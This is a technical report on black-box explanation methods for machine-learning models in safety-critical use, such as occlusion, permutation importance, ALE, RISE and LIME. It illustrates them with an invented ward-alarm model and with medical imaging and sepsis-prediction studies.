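# Model-Agnostic Explanations of Machine-Learning Models in Safety-Critical Use: How They Work and How Far They Can Be Trusted

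## What a black-box explanation is and why safety work asks for one

A model-agnostic explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves using only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. Someone submits a case, such as a patient's record or an X-ray, notes the output, changes part of the case and submits it again. After enough of these queries, a procedure summarizes the outputs in a form a person can understand, such as a number for each input feature, a small formula that approximates the model near one case, a rule, or a description of what would have to be different for the output to change. The procedure treats the model as a "black box", meaning it doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a linear formula.

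A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to a prediction. A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the black box, either near one case or everywhere. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why an alarm sounded for a particular patient, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole population of cases. All of these explanations are post hoc, which means someone computes them after the model has been trained.

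### Explanations that use the model's internals

Anyone with the model's code and weights can also use model-specific methods. For a neural network, for example, a program can compute from the weights how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel of an image changes, and display the result as a heatmap. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), which reviews methods for models that work on microscope slides, lists these methods' close tie to the trained network as their strength. Their weakness is that the signal is correlational and shifts with the scanner, the stain and the institution.

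A developer can also build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. The model then serves as its own explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls this model-based interpretation, as opposed to post hoc interpretation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, made an early case for explaining models without looking inside them. A team that chooses a readable model is limited to one form of explanation, but different people need different forms. They cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who analysed 29,050. If the explanation is separate from the model, the team can change either without changing the other, and can compare two quite different models in the same terms. To demonstrate this, they explained how two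 classifiers judged the sentiment of the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier was a simple formula over single words, and the other was a neural network whose inputs no person could interpret. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights.

The neural network's chart gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together produced the positive judgement. A list of separate weights cannot show that an effect depends on a combination of words, and this limitation is important later in the report.

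Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that local explanations can disagree with one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently in different cases, and that some settings may require an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons. Most methods query only a sample of the possible inputs, and as *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out, the explanation varies with the sample.

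### Who has only query access

Many people with a stake in a model's safety cannot inspect its internals. A company may sell a device without publishing the model inside it, or run the model on its own servers and let customers only send inputs and receive outputs. Innani and colleagues note that perturbation methods still apply to such vendor models, because these methods need neither gradients nor weights.

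One widely used black-box model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, released it in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum. A person could read it if Epic disclosed the weights, so it was opaque because Epic owned it, not because it was complex. The second version, from 2022, is a large ensemble of decision trees, and Epic reported 731 hospitals using it in August 2025.

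Access also comes in degrees. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe how their hospital group trained the second version on its own patients' data, while Epic fixed the architecture and the inputs. Epic's customers can obtain the full details of the model's development, but a patient or an independent researcher may not be able to. A hospital that receives a score for every patient every fifteen minutes also needs the query access that explanation methods require, which means a way to submit records with one value changed and everything else the same.

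### A model that relies on staff concern

The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, and Wong and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to its poor performance. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can do well on past records by detecting that suspicion. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who evaluated the model, raised the same concern about the health data it relies on.

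Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well such traces alone can predict patient outcomes. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using demographic details and the tests, drugs and procedures that hospitals charged for on the first day, but no test results or vital signs. For death in hospital, the networks reached an area under the curve of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A published model with full clinical records had reached 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals and time windows, but the gap is small given how much clinical information the networks lacked.

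The evidence on the second Epic model is mixed. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before staff first ordered a lactate test, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a separate measure of precision rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too. When they kept only the predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, performance did not fall.

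Image models can pick up similar cues even when no column in the data reveals them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an area under the curve of 0.861, and neural networks could identify the hospital from the X-ray almost without error. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes a similar failure in a COVID-19 model, which had learned to recognize whether patients were lying down.

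An invented example, the ward-alarm model, reduces the problem to a size that anyone can check by hand. A hospital ward uses it to flag patients who may be deteriorating. It has three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: high lactate in the blood (L), fast breathing (B), and whether staff have taken an X-ray with a portable machine at the bedside (P). The score is

f = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40LP

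and the alarm sounds at 0.5 or above. The product LP equals 1 only when the patient has both high lactate and a portable X-ray.

| High lactate (L) | Fast breathing (B) | Score without portable X-ray (P = 0) | Score with portable X-ray (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70, alarm |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80, alarm |

Staff wheel a portable machine to the bedside when a patient worries them or is too ill to move. P therefore records the staff's concern and nothing about the patient's physiology. It correlates with deterioration in past records, so a model that uses it will look accurate on them. But the alarm is meant for patients nobody has worried about yet, and for them P is 0. Their score cannot exceed 0.40, so the alarm cannot sound, however abnormal their lactate and breathing are. P is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts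 the outcome in the data for reasons that will not hold in use.

The patient with L = B = P = 1 scores 0.80, and the alarm sounds. The alarm may well be right, but a safety engineer needs an explanation of this model, whichever method produces it, to reveal the reliance on P.

### Four uses, with different demands

How much an explanation must reveal, and how quickly, depends on who needs it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), written from a safety-engineering perspective, lists six purposes for explanations: clarity about the model or its predictions, compliance with law and standards, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, the ability to challenge a decision, and continual improvement. For each kind of stakeholder, it sets out when the explanation must arrive, whether it should be local or global, and which methods are candidates. McDermid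 and colleagues drew the purposes from their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them, so the scheme is best treated as provisional.

Errors in an explanation do the least harm when developers use it to find faults before release. A developer who sees a large attribution on P can retrain the model without it and measure what changes. If the lead is false, the developer has only wasted some work. McDermid and colleagues concentrate on people outside the development team, but their worked example applies here too. They compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. But DeepLIFT, a model-specific attribution method, showed that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while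 the other gave more to the depth of breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the second network is less biased, since ignoring a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias. Agreement with clinical expectation also doesn't prove that the chart describes the network accurately, though the chart does show the developer where to look.

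A regulator needs more than an explanation for one patient, because approving a model means judging, before deployment, how it will behave across its whole range of use. The regulator must often assess a negative claim, for instance that the model does not depend on staff concern, and a set of unsuspicious local explanations is weak evidence for such a claim. In the ward-alarm model, P has no effect for any patient with normal lactate, so explanations for a hundred such patients would all correctly show P having no effect. McDermid and colleagues therefore suggest global approaches for the regulator: readable models, adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make the model err), and a search for the training cases that most influenced the model. They expect explanations to become part of the assurance case, the structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe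 to deploy.

A nurse deciding whether to act on an alarm needs a local explanation immediately and has no time to test it. But the nurse has knowledge from outside the model. Someone who ordered the X-ray as a precaution can discount an alarm based on it, if the explanation mentions it. The need for speed limits the choice of method, because perturbation requires many runs of the model. Some techniques need thousands for a single microscope slide, according to Innani and colleagues. A more awkward problem is that explanations usually come only with alarms. The patient with high lactate, fast breathing and no X-ray scores 0.40, so no alarm sounds and nobody receives an explanation to question.

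An incident investigator may later review that patient's case. Investigators have time, and they can run the model again if someone has kept the exact inputs and the exact version. McDermid and colleagues suggest using local methods to explain the event and global ones to find out whether the model could fail other patients in the same way. One candidate explanation is a counterfactual, a similar case with a different result: with a portable X-ray on record, the same patient would have scored 0.80. This is true of the model but would be absurd as advice to the ward, since taking an X-ray does not change how ill a patient is. The investigator therefore has to go back to the people who put P into the training data. McDermid and colleagues insist on this step because explanation methods describe how a prediction came about but cannot supply good reasons for it, which have to come from the people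 who made the design decisions.

### What to change, what to substitute, how to summarise

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including several of the most widely used, all simulate removing features and observe the effect. The methods differ in three design choices: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise the results. Covert and colleagues combined these options to assemble more than 60 new methods. In practice, anyone producing or judging an explanation has to decide what to perturb, what to put in its place, and how to summarise the results.

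A method may perturb one input at a time or several together. The choice matters in the ward-alarm model because L and P affect the output jointly, as "not" and "bad" do in the sentiment example.

The contribution a method assigns to P depends on the value that replaces it. The model needs some value for P, so "removing" the X-ray means substituting something for it. For the patient who scores 0.80, substituting "no X-ray" brings the score to 0.40, and P appears to contribute 0.40. Many methods instead average over background data, a set of cases that supplies stand-in values. If half the background patients had a portable X-ray, the average score is 0.60 and the contribution of P shrinks to 0.20. If four in five had one, it shrinks to 0.08. Such proportions are realistic. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai films labelled as portable or not, Zech and colleagues counted 31,838 as portable. Substitutes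 can also produce off-distribution inputs, which are cases unlike anything the model meets in use. Innani and colleagues note that blanking out a patch of a microscope slide creates an area that is not tissue and distorts the attribution.

An explanation also depends on whether it covers the score or the alarm. Fast breathing (B) always adds 0.10 to the ward-alarm score, so an explanation of the score will give B a nonzero value. But the alarm doesn't depend on B in any row of the table, so an explanation of the alarm would give B zero. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who sees only one can't tell whether it explains the score or the alarm.

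## Changing inputs and measuring the effect on the output

The simplest perturbation method changes one input of one case and records how far the output moves. People who work with images call it occlusion, because they make the change by covering part of the picture, but it works equally well on a patient record. Take a case x, replace input j with a stand-in value r, leave everything else alone and compute

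a_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j = r)

The ward-alarm patient with L = B = P = 1 scores 0.80. With 0 as the stand-in, replacing L lowers the score by 0.60 (to 0.20), replacing B lowers it by 0.10 (to 0.70), and replacing P lowers it by 0.40 (to 0.40). These drops add up to 1.10, but the patient scores only 0.70 more than an all-zero record. Occlusion produces the extra 0.40 by counting the term 0.40LP twice, because the term vanishes when either L or P is set to 0.

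An occlusion value therefore measures only how much the score would change if this one input were different, not the input's share of the score. For P the value is correct, and it is enough to alert a safety engineer.

Occlusion can also understate a region's importance. Suppose a slide contains two tumours, and the model would give a positive result for either one alone. Covering one leaves the score high, so each tumour gets a value near zero. Shapley values account for joint effects by averaging each input's effect over all subsets of the other inputs.

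An image has too many pixels to change one by one, so the usual procedure slides a patch across it. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes the common version, which uses a grey patch. In the experiments of *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), the patches measured 50 by 50 pixels and moved 25 pixels at a time, which makes 361 positions on a 500-by-500 image. A pixel covered by several patches received the average of the drops they caused in the model's output. A large patch may cover several features at once and a small one gives noisy estimates, so Innani and colleagues recommend trying several sizes. In the adversarial-training experiments, the maps for a conventionally trained model gave noticeable weight to the margins of the image. The model may have relied on the margins or reacted to the patch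 itself, and occlusion alone can't show which.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance covers a whole dataset, and it measures lost accuracy rather than a change in score. It requires records with known outcomes. The analyst computes the model's average error, shuffles the values of feature j among the records so that each patient carries somebody else's value, computes the average error again and subtracts. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, write this as

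ν_j = (1/n) Σ loss(y, f(x with x_j shuffled)) − (1/n) Σ loss(y, f(x))

Suppose each ward-alarm input equals 1 for half the patients, independently of the others. Suppose also that the outcomes equal the model's scores, so the initial error is zero, and that the loss is squared error. Shuffling P changes its value in about half the records. The change moves the score by 0.40 where L is 1, giving a squared error of 0.16, and has no effect where L is 0. The importance of P is therefore ½ × ½ × 0.16 = 0.04. For B it is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. Changing L moves the score by 0.20 without a portable X-ray and by 0.60 with one, so the importance of L is ½ × (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.10. L now looks twenty times as important as B, partly because squaring exaggerates large effects.

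In practice the outcomes come from patients, not from the model, so a feature gets a high value only if the model uses it and it helps predict what happened. P would get a high value on the ward's past records, and no one could tell from that value that P is spurious.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Neither method so far shows the shape of a relationship, for instance whether risk rises steadily with lactate or jumps at a threshold. Partial dependence does. For each of K values v, the analyst sets feature j to v in every record, keeps the other values and averages the outputs:

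PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other values of record i)

For P in the ward-alarm model, the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.45, but no single patient's score rises by 0.20. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves to show such cases. They use the same outputs as partial dependence, but the analyst draws one line per record instead of averaging. The lines are flat for patients with normal lactate and rise by 0.40 for those with high lactate. A regulator who saw only the average would underestimate the effect of P on the patients for whom the alarm can sound.

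### Correlated inputs and accumulated local effects

These figures assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely true of hospital records. Shuffling or overwriting one column breaks its link with the others. Borgonovo and colleagues give examples of the "impossible data" that can result, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) plotted the problem for two strongly correlated features. The real data lay along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. Much of the importance value then came from regions far from the training data, where a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) approximates the real relationship poorly. This overstated the importance of the correlated features.

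To see what this does to an explanation, suppose that on one ward high lactate and portable X-rays always occur together, so that L = P for every patient. Three different models now give identical scores for everyone on the ward:

| Model | Importance of P after shuffling |
|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40LP (the ward-alarm model) | 0.04 |
| 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40P | 0.08 |
| 0.10 + 0.60L + 0.10B | 0 |

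The differences come entirely from invented patients who have only one of the two. Whether that makes the values misleading depends on what the analyst wants to know. The values are a poor guide to the model's past behaviour on this ward. But the alarm exists for patients with high lactate and no X-ray, and such a patient scores at most 0.40 under the first two models and at least 0.70 under the third. An input outside the training distribution can still occur in use, and a safety engineer needs to know what the model does with it.

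Borgonovo and colleagues instead restrict the shuffling. They rescale the data, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. They tested this on a regression model of Boston house values. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is about 84, so the shuffled model did worse than predicting the average value for every house. Restricted shuffling cut the importance to about 0.72, but a second restricted method left it at 54, so the correction depends heavily on which restriction the analyst uses. Extrapolation mattered less for their neural network and random forest.

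Restricted shuffling also measures something different, the information that a feature carries and the others lack. In an artificial test by Borgonovo and colleagues, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 lowered the correct importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although neither coefficient changed. On the ward where L always equals P, restricted shuffling would give P an importance of exactly zero for all three models, including the two that use it, so a zero from this method does not show that a model ignores staff concern. An analyst with the training data could also drop P and fit a new model. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) calls the resulting loss of accuracy exclusion importance, and notes that when features are correlated it measures something different from permutation importance.

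Partial dependence has the same weakness, and Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to repair it. One tempting fix is to average the outputs only over real records whose value lies near v. This avoids impossible patients, but it mixes up the features. If patients with high lactate also breathe fast, the curve for lactate will include the effect of breathing. ALE averages small differences instead:

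1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of records in each.
2. For each record, query the model twice, with the feature at the lower and then the upper edge of the record's own interval, and everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

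As a formula, before the shift,

ALE_j(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, other values of i) − f(z_{k−1}, other values of i)]

where z_k is the upper edge of interval k, n_k is the number of records in it, and k(v) is the interval that contains v. Each query stays close to a real record, and the subtraction cancels whatever the other features contribute on their own.

Apley tested this on 200 points with two closely correlated inputs and a known response, x₁ + x₂². Partial dependence on a fitted decision tree put the curve for x₁ far too high at low values, because it used predictions from a region with no data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true ones. With neural networks, ALE was accurate in all 50 repetitions, each with fresh data, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use. ALE also needs fewer model queries. It takes 2n per feature regardless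 of the number of intervals, K, while partial dependence takes K × n, which is 25 times as many when K is 50.

ALE helps less when features interact. For the response x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of ρ, the partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere, while ALE gives ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley doesn't consider either curve clearly more meaningful, and advises looking at the joint effect of both features. The same advice applies to the term LP. ALE also can't take small steps along a yes/no input. With a single interval from 0 to 1, it makes the same substitutions for P as partial dependence and returns the same 0.20. When Borgonovo and colleagues built importance scores from ALE differences, one score still ranked the features wrongly in their artificial test, which they attributed to extrapolation.

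Readers of an ALE curve should also check its vertical scale. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applied ALE with 20 intervals to a model of survival times, and its curves are in units of log relative hazard, not probability.

### Random masks for images

Changing many parts of an image at once gives a model the chance to reveal effects that depend on combinations. *RISE* (2018), short for randomized input sampling for explanation, does this with random masks. The program draws a coarse grid, switches each cell off with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the image by the mask, records the model's output for the class of interest, and repeats this N times. The importance of pixel i is the average of the masks at that pixel, weighted by the outputs:

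S_i = (1/N) Σ f(x ⊙ M) · M_i

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid to explain models that detect manufacturing defects. Such a grid allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on/off patterns, so the map is an estimate from a tiny sample of them.

Covert and colleagues show that S_i divided by the average mask value equals the mean output over the masked images in which pixel i is visible, if the soft edges are ignored. Suppose RISE masks the ward-alarm patient's inputs, keeping each at 1 with probability one half and otherwise setting it to 0. The mean score is then 0.55 when L stays, 0.40 when B stays and 0.45 when P stays. An input with no effect would get 0.35, the mean over all masks. A RISE map therefore gives a positive value even to irrelevant parts of an image, and only the differences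 between regions are informative.

The table shows the values each method gives for the ward-alarm model, where d is the number of inputs, n the number of records, K the number of grid values and N the number of masks. The rows for occlusion and RISE are for the patient with L = B = P = 1. The other rows assume independent inputs that each equal 1 half the time. For the three kinds of curve, the value is how much the curve rises as the input goes from 0 to 1.

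| Method | Question | Queries | L | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does this score fall if one input changes? | d + 1 per case | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy goes when the feature's values are scrambled? | n(d + 1) for one shuffle of every feature | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score vary with the feature? | K × n per feature | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
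| ICE curves | How does each record's score vary with the feature? | the same K × n | 0.20 or 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 or 0.40 |
| ALE | How does the score vary over small steps from real records? | 2n per feature | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| RISE | What is the mean score of masked copies that keep this input? | N per case | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A program can also search for the important regions instead of sampling at random. A greedy search starts from a blank image and, at each step, adds the region that raises the output most. With 64 regions, a full ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a step-by-step search can miss evidence that works only in combination. In the ward-alarm model, for example, adding P to an all-zero record doesn't change the output, although removing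 P from the full record lowers it by 0.40.

RISE needs a single number from the model, but an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a category. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE, when adapted to detectors, mainly explains the category and not the position. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced an extension called D-RISE. The user picks one detected box. For each masked image, the program compares the new boxes with the chosen one on both position and category, and weights the mask by the similarity of the best match. Otherwise, the procedure is the same as in RISE.

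D-RISE produces a separate map for every detection, which helps with false alarms. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a scan on which the model drew two boxes, although only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE could explain the false box separately, while the maps from the other methods mixed the two.

### What to put in place of the missing part

When a method covers part of an image, the general recipe for the replacement is

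x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + r ⊙ M

where M is 1 in the covered region and r is the replacement. RISE makes this choice implicitly, since multiplying by a mask sets the hidden pixels to zero. Depending on how the software scales pixel values, zero may mean black or the average colour of the training images. Neither is neutral. On a chest X-ray black means air, so a black patch over a lung can resemble a collapsed lung.

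When a grey square covers part of a pathology slide, the tumour score may fall because the tumour is hidden or because the square doesn't look like tissue. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, compared six ways of filling the covered regions on 100 tumour patches from lymph-node slides. They produced heatmaps with seven methods, covered the highlighted regions in stages and tracked the model's tumour probability. Full-Grad's heatmaps matched the real tumours best. For these heatmaps, the average probability across the stages was 0.37 with the mean colour, 0.48 with blur, 0.49 with black and 0.53 with healthy tissue painted in by a generative model. The same regions therefore look more or less important depending on the fill.

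Afshar and colleagues argue for trusting the generated tissue most. They measured how different each altered image looked from the original, with lower scores meaning more alike. At the largest mask, black scored 0.56, the mean colour 0.45, blur 0.39 and generated tissue 0.22. They treat this score as a measure of how far the image has moved off-distribution. But a generator that painted the tumour back in would score lowest, so a low score doesn't show that the fill removed the evidence. The tumour probability may have stayed higher with generated tissue because the solid fills had been distorting it, or because the generated tissue removed less of the evidence.

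Sources disagree about blur too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls blurring and generative infilling good candidates for erasing information, but Afshar and colleagues object that blur obscures features without removing them. The textbook also warns that a constant fill need not remove information, since a model may predict from the pattern of the mask. For example, a grey patch cut to the outline of a tumour still shows the outline. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that transformers, networks that process an image as a set of separate patches, offer a more natural way to leave parts out. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, switch off units inside the network, where zero does mean absence. A customer who can only query the model lacks the access that both remedies require.

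Generative infilling needs only query access and is popular in medical imaging. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), it produces images that remain in-distribution. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), a text-to-image model replaced part of a picture with the class that the classifier had ranked second. But the generator could not draw some classes, and when the gap exceeded half the image, it often just added another object. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the explanation now depends on a second black box.

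In an invented driving case, a car's camera system detects a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and an engineer wants to know whether it would also detect someone crossing elsewhere. If the engineer blacks out the stripes, the system might fail because of the black patch rather than the missing stripes. Infilling could replace the stripes with plain asphalt, which would be a fair test. But pedestrians in a generator's street-scene training data are mostly on crossings, so the generator may put the stripes back. The system would then still detect the pedestrian, and the stripes would appear not to matter. This is the same failure as restricted shuffling on the ward where L always equals P, because a realistic replacement preserves the correlations that the engineer wants to break. Enlarging the mask, an option in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), can remove leftover traces such as the end of a stripe,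 but not the correlations the generator learned in training.

The engineer can at least look at the filled image before querying the detector. *CPathOGen* (2026) builds such a check into its procedure for pathology. It generates tissue images in which one chosen feature changes and the other modelled features stay the same, then verifies the change before running the model under test. This can also show which property of the tissue a model responds to, whereas heatmaps can only mark where on a slide it is sensitive.

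## Fitting a simple local model: LIME

RISE averages a model's outputs over many masked copies of a case. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, starts from the same kind of queries but fits a small formula to the outputs. The formula is a surrogate for the model near one case, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* It has six steps:

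1. Divide the case into components that a person can read. In text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. In a table each component is a column with a range, such as "lactate above 2.4".
2. Create perturbed samples by switching off random sets of components. This means deleting a word, turning a superpixel grey, or giving a column a value from outside the range.
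3. Submit every sample to the model and record the output.
4. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a weighted linear formula that predicts the output from which components are on.
6. Report the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π_x(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, z is a perturbed sample, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that shows which components are on. The weight π_x(z) is an exponential kernel, in which D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives much weight only to samples very similar to x, while a large σ weights all samples almost equally. SHAP solves nearly the same problem with weights derived from Shapley values.

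Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than K components, to limit the explanation's length. Trying every set of K components would take too long, so they chose the set with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the formula by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

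### Spurious features that LIME exposed

One of the first tests of LIME used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

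Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a flawed image classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

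Judging a whole model requires choosing which cases to explain. SP-LIME, from the same paper, explains many cases and adds up the weight each component receives across them. It then picks a small set of cases that together cover the heavily weighted components, avoiding cases that repeat one another. This would help with the ward-alarm model, where the predictions for a hundred patients with normal lactate could all be unaffected by the portable X-ray.

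In both tests, LIME could highlight a specific cue, either a word or a patch of snow. It cannot do this for a cue spread across the whole image, because the cue doesn't belong to any particular superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro, which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain. Similarly, if one of the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied recognised a hospital by the overall contrast of its X-rays, a LIME heatmap would not show this.

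### One patient at several kernel widths

The ward-alarm patient with high lactate, fast breathing and a portable X-ray (L = B = P = 1) scores 0.80. The model has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. With equal weights, the fitted surrogate is

g = 0.40L + 0.10B + 0.20P

Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.84. If the kernel is so narrow that only the patient and the three records with one change count, the surrogate becomes

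g = −0.30 + 0.60L + 0.10B + 0.40P

The coefficient of P doubles because the effect of P depends on L. Equal weights average over high and normal lactate and give 0.20, which is the average effect of P over all eight inputs and the same value as partial dependence. The narrow kernel keeps this patient's lactate high and gives 0.40, which is the effect of changing P for this patient and the same value as occlusion. Both values are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the kernel width can't tell which effect a coefficient describes.

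The coefficients change gradually between these extremes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the LIME software's kernel as exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width and D² is the number of changed inputs. The extra 2 means that the same width gives a broader neighbourhood than in the original formula. The table below uses this kernel and assumes that each input equals 1 in half the samples.

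| Kernel width | Weight of a record with one change | L | B | P | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 1.30, the default for three inputs | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Near zero | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The equal-weight surrogate has an R-squared of 0.84, yet it gives the same patient without a portable X-ray a score of 0.50, enough to sound the alarm, while the model gives 0.40, which is too low to sound it. The perfect R-squared in the last row is little evidence that the surrogate matches the model on other records, because four numbers can always fit four records exactly. That surrogate gives a patient with all inputs at zero a score of −0.30, while the model gives 0.10.

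A wide kernel can also mislead a nurse about a patient with normal lactate, fast breathing and a portable X-ray. The X-ray has no effect on this patient's score, but LIME at its default kernel width gives it a coefficient of 0.17.

According to LIME's documentation, the default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. This makes the kernel much less local than readers might expect from the method's name. A sample that differs from the patient in all d columns has a weight of exp(−d/(2 × 0.5625 × d)), or 0.41 for any d, so every sample counts at least 41% as much as the patient's own record.

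A report should give the width as a number, because the word "default" doesn't identify it either. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same software, sets it to 25 for every table, which in the ward-alarm example is practically equal weighting. Published descriptions of the default also differ. For a table with ten columns, the documented default is 2.37, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives 2.74, and the default described for the R version in SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*, a teaching text, gives 3.16.

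Choosing a very small width creates another problem. The software fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found the penalty negligible at ordinary widths but not at small ones, where most samples carry almost no weight. With a width of 0.25 and 5,000 samples, the penalty would shrink the coefficient of P from 0.40 to about 0.07.

### What the coefficients measure

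For numerical columns, the software needs a training set to define the ranges. By default it divides each column into four ranges with equal numbers of records. To make a sample, it picks a range at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the range's edges. Because it samples each column independently, it can combine values that never occur together, just as shuffling can. For yes/no columns, it draws values at the frequency found in the training set. If four in five patients in that set had a portable X-ray, the coefficient of L under equal weighting would be 0.52 instead of 0.40.

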